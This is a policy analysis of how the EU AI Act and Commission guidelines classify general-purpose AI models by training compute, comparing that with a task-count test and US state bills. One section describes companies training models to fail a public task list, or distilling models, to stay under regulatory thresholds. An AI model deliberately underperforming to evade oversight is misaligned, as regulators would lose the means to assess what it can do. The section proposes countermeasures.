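The billion-parameter mark is low. Burden and colleagues scored language models for the Commission's research service, and four models with between one and eleven billion parameters fell below even the lowest threshold they tried. Recital 98 would make all four general-purpose if their training data count as "large", which the recital does not define.

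### Computing power in place of a task list

The Commission considered a task list and rejected it. In the EU AI Office's April 2025 *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, officials wrote that the potential uses of these models were too varied for a precise list, and that benchmarks were still "too immature" to classify models reliably. They also wanted a test that small companies could easily apply to themselves.

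Under the final version, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model is probably general-purpose if its developers used more than $10^{23}$ floating-point operations (FLOP) to train it and it can generate language (text or speech), images from text or video from text. A floating-point operation is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, and the total number used in training is the model's training compute. The Commission singles out language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason.

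For most language models, a provider can estimate training compute from two numbers:

$$C \approx 6 \times P \times D,$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data, counting repeats. The 6 arises because a model does about two operations per parameter to process a token and about four more to learn from it. A model with a billion parameters therefore reaches $10^{23}$ FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens.

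A model that passes the test is still not general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks, and a model that fails it is general-purpose if it can do a wide range. In both cases, the provider has to apply the definition in Article 3(63) directly.

### The Commission's examples under a task count

Nine of the ten worked examples in the guidelines are models trained with $10^{24}$ FLOP, ten times the threshold. The table compares the Commission's answers with rough estimates of how many O\*NET task statements each model could complete by itself and how many it could help with.

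| What the model does | Passes the two-part test | General-purpose | Tasks completed | Tasks helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handles text of all kinds | Yes | Yes | Hundreds or more | Thousands |
| Transcribes speech | Yes | No | A few | Hundreds |
| Reads text aloud | Yes | No | A few | Dozens |
| Sharpens images | Yes | No | None or one | Dozens |
| Fills in damaged images | Yes | No | One or two | Dozens |
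| Plays chess or video games | No | No | None | None |
| Models weather or physical systems | No | No | A few | Dozens |
| Sings lyrics it is given | Yes | No | One or two | A few |
| Makes sound effects, with poor speech | Yes | No | One or two | A few |

The tenth example is a language model trained with $10^{22}$ FLOP that can do only a few things, and the Commission says it is not general-purpose.

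The two-part test alone gives the right answer for four of these ten examples, and the exception for narrow models corrects the other six. This score is harsh because the Commission chose most of the examples to illustrate the exception. Two of the six also look like drafting errors. Sharpening and repairing images do not involve generating an image from text, so the final test, read literally, already excludes them. The April draft covered any model that could generate images, and the examples seem to reflect that broader test.

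Moës's proposed threshold of ten tasks would classify all nine models in the table as the Commission does if a model had to complete each task by itself. It would misclassify some models if helping with part of a task were enough. Even under the stricter rule, a transcription model would come closest to being misclassified, because ten kinds of secretary and clerk could each have a task statement about typing up recordings.

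The game-playing model scores zero only because few people earn a living at chess or video games. On a list of games, it could score very high. DeepMind's 2022 research model Gato learned 604 tasks, most of them video games and simulated robot control, and reached at least half of an expert's score on about 450. By a plain count, it would score about forty-five times Moës's threshold.

Almost all the Commission's examples are easy, because each narrow model has one stated purpose and is classified on the assumption that it can do nothing else. The April draft included a harder example, a model trained only on computer code. Officials said it might fall outside the rules because coding was a narrow set of tasks. The final guidelines omit this example and treat code as a kind of text. Coding can count as one task or more than a thousand, depending on the list. A model that works only with legal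 documents would raise the same question, since it might draft contracts, summarise judgments and write letters to clients. Such a model could easily pass the two-part test, and its provider would then have to decide without further guidance whether these are distinct tasks.

### Why the threshold rose tenfold

The draft set the threshold at $10^{22}$ FLOP. The AI Office had worked from recital 98 and looked at four models with roughly a billion parameters, for which developers had used between $3 \times 10^{21}$ and $1.2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP.

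For the final version, the Commission dropped the two models at the bottom, kept the other two and added six, most of them trained on far more data. It explains that non-commercial groups had trained the dropped models purely for research, so they did not represent the models the Act is meant to cover. The eight figures run from $7.5 \times 10^{22}$ to $6.5 \times 10^{23}$. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) points out that the higher threshold means fewer models will qualify by default.

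Who trained a model doesn't show how many tasks it can do, so the threshold mostly reflects how much data companies typically use to train small models. The threshold also fits recital 98 badly. One of the eight reference models has 3.8 billion parameters, well above the recital's mark of one billion, but falls below $10^{23}$ FLOP because it was trained on only 3.3 trillion tokens. Another has only 600 million parameters but exceeds $10^{23}$ FLOP because it was trained on 36 trillion tokens.

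The Commission does not name its reference models, but some are easy to recognise. The 3.8-billion-parameter model matches Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, which its developers reported in 2024 to perform about as well as GPT-3.5 on standard tests. The model with the highest compute matches Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, which Burden and colleagues rated well below GPT-3.5 Turbo. So the weaker model probably has almost nine times the compute of the stronger one and easily passes the compute threshold, while the stronger one misses it.

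### Cost and certainty

Compute takes much less work to measure than tasks. A provider can calculate it by multiplying numbers it already has, while grading one system on GDPval's 220 public tasks took about a year of one person's working time. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a comment on the draft guidelines listed in the German parliament's lobby register, says that providers will have to track compute anyway to report energy use. The comment supported compute as an imperfect measure for now, but asked for an optional test of capabilities alongside it.

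Providers can also estimate compute early. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that compute is the most suitable way to identify models that deserve regulatory scrutiny, because it correlates with capabilities and risks, and outsiders can verify it. This is a good argument for using compute as a first filter, but it is mostly about how powerful and dangerous a model is. Compute is a much weaker indicator of range, since a chess program and a chatbot can both be trained with $10^{24}$ FLOP. This is why the Commission had to add a condition about what a model can generate.

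Compute estimates are imprecise. The Commission estimated that its reference image model used about $1.08 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, assuming its chips ran at 50% of their maximum speed. At 46%, the total would be just below the $10^{23}$ threshold. Providers may also be off by up to 30% of the figure they report, so a company that reports $8 \times 10^{22}$ in good faith could really be slightly above the threshold. Checking from outside is harder still. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, discusses the difficulty of verifying training runs, including undeclared ones.

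A compute figure also does not fully settle a company's legal position. The guidelines do not bind providers, the Court of Justice of the European Union has the final say, and the Commission promises to look at each case individually. A model below the threshold can still be general-purpose.

The Brussels think tank CERRE (2025) objects that thresholds based only on compute depart from the Act's original aim of treating all technologies alike. The objection seems stronger against the condition about outputs. A model that let a robot cook, clean, fold laundry and load lorries would do a wide range of tasks by any ordinary standard. If it produced only movements, it would fail the two-part test however much compute went into it, and only the exception could bring it under the rules.

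### Avoiding the threshold

Uuk and colleagues warned that if the task list is public, a company could train its model to fail on purpose to avoid regulation. If a model counted as general-purpose once it could do ten tasks, the company could keep nine abilities and suppress the rest, and a customer might later restore the missing ones with a little extra training. Regulators could instead draw secret tasks at random from a long list. The company would then have to suppress many more abilities, which would make the model worse for paying customers. A suppressed ability may also still count in law, since the definition covers what a model is "capable of", but the regulator would have to prove that the model had it.

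A company can't undo compute it has already used, so this trick does not work against a compute threshold. But it can shift compute to steps that don't count toward the threshold. For the $10^{23}$ test, the Commission counts only the compute that directly updates the model's own parameters. Suppose a company uses a model with 100 billion parameters to generate 5 trillion tokens of training text. At two operations per parameter per token, this takes about $10^{24}$ FLOP. The company then trains a model with 3 billion parameters on that text, which takes $6 \times 3 \times 10^9 \times 5 \times 10^{12} = 9 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. Under the guidelines' wording, the small model falls just below the threshold, although the whole project used about eleven times that much compute.

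Training a small model on a larger one's output is called distillation, and companies mostly do it because small models are cheap to run, not to escape regulation. Either way, the small model may be able to do far more than its compute suggests. The Commission can still treat it as general-purpose under the exception, but it would need evidence of which tasks the model can do.

### How quickly each method goes out of date

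A task count goes out of date fairly slowly. If drafting a contract competently counts as a task in 2025, it still counts in 2030, even if every new model can do it by then. The list needs new tasks as work changes, and it becomes less useful if developers train on it, but the standard can stay the same.

A compute threshold goes out of date faster because developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same compute. In 2024 researchers led by Anson Ho at Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of language modelling had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that rate held, by about October 2027 a developer could use $10^{22}$ FLOP to match the ability that took $10^{23}$ in July 2025. The draft's threshold would then cover the same abilities as the final one did when it was published. Progress since 2023 may have been faster, which would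 make the date earlier.

Developers have been training small models on more and more data, as the Commission's reference models illustrate. This pushes some weak models above the threshold while more efficient ones stay below it, so raising or lowering the threshold can't fix both errors. The Commission has said it will review the guidelines when technology or experience requires, and may take benchmarks into account in future.

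The strengths of the two methods suggest using both. Compute can quickly classify most models, and a test on randomly drawn tasks can settle the disputed cases. The guidelines already have this structure but don't describe the second test.

### Enforcement in 2026 and bills in American states

The Commission does not appear to have revised the guidelines since July 2025, though its powers have grown. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission could evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines from 2 August 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests show officials expect companies to have already checked whether their models are general-purpose.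 Companies whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Official technical standards could eventually fill some of the gaps, but by October 2026 the Commission had not yet asked the standards bodies to write any for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025), updated that month. Moës, who is familiar with the idea of a task threshold, is now vice-chair of the scientific panel that advises on the Act (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

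In early 2025 Virginia's legislature passed House Bill 2094, which defined a general-purpose model in almost the same terms as Article 3(63) of the EU AI Act, including the phrase "wide range of distinct tasks". The bill included no compute figure, so companies and courts would have had to interpret the phrase without one. Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed the bill in March 2025.

California's Senate Bill 53, which became law that September, uses the version with "distinctive". It defines a foundation model partly as one that is adaptable to "a wide range of distinctive tasks". But the law's main duties apply only to developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, a thousand times the EU's figure for general-purpose models. The phrase about tasks would decide a case only if a company trained a model with that much compute and then argued that the model was narrow.
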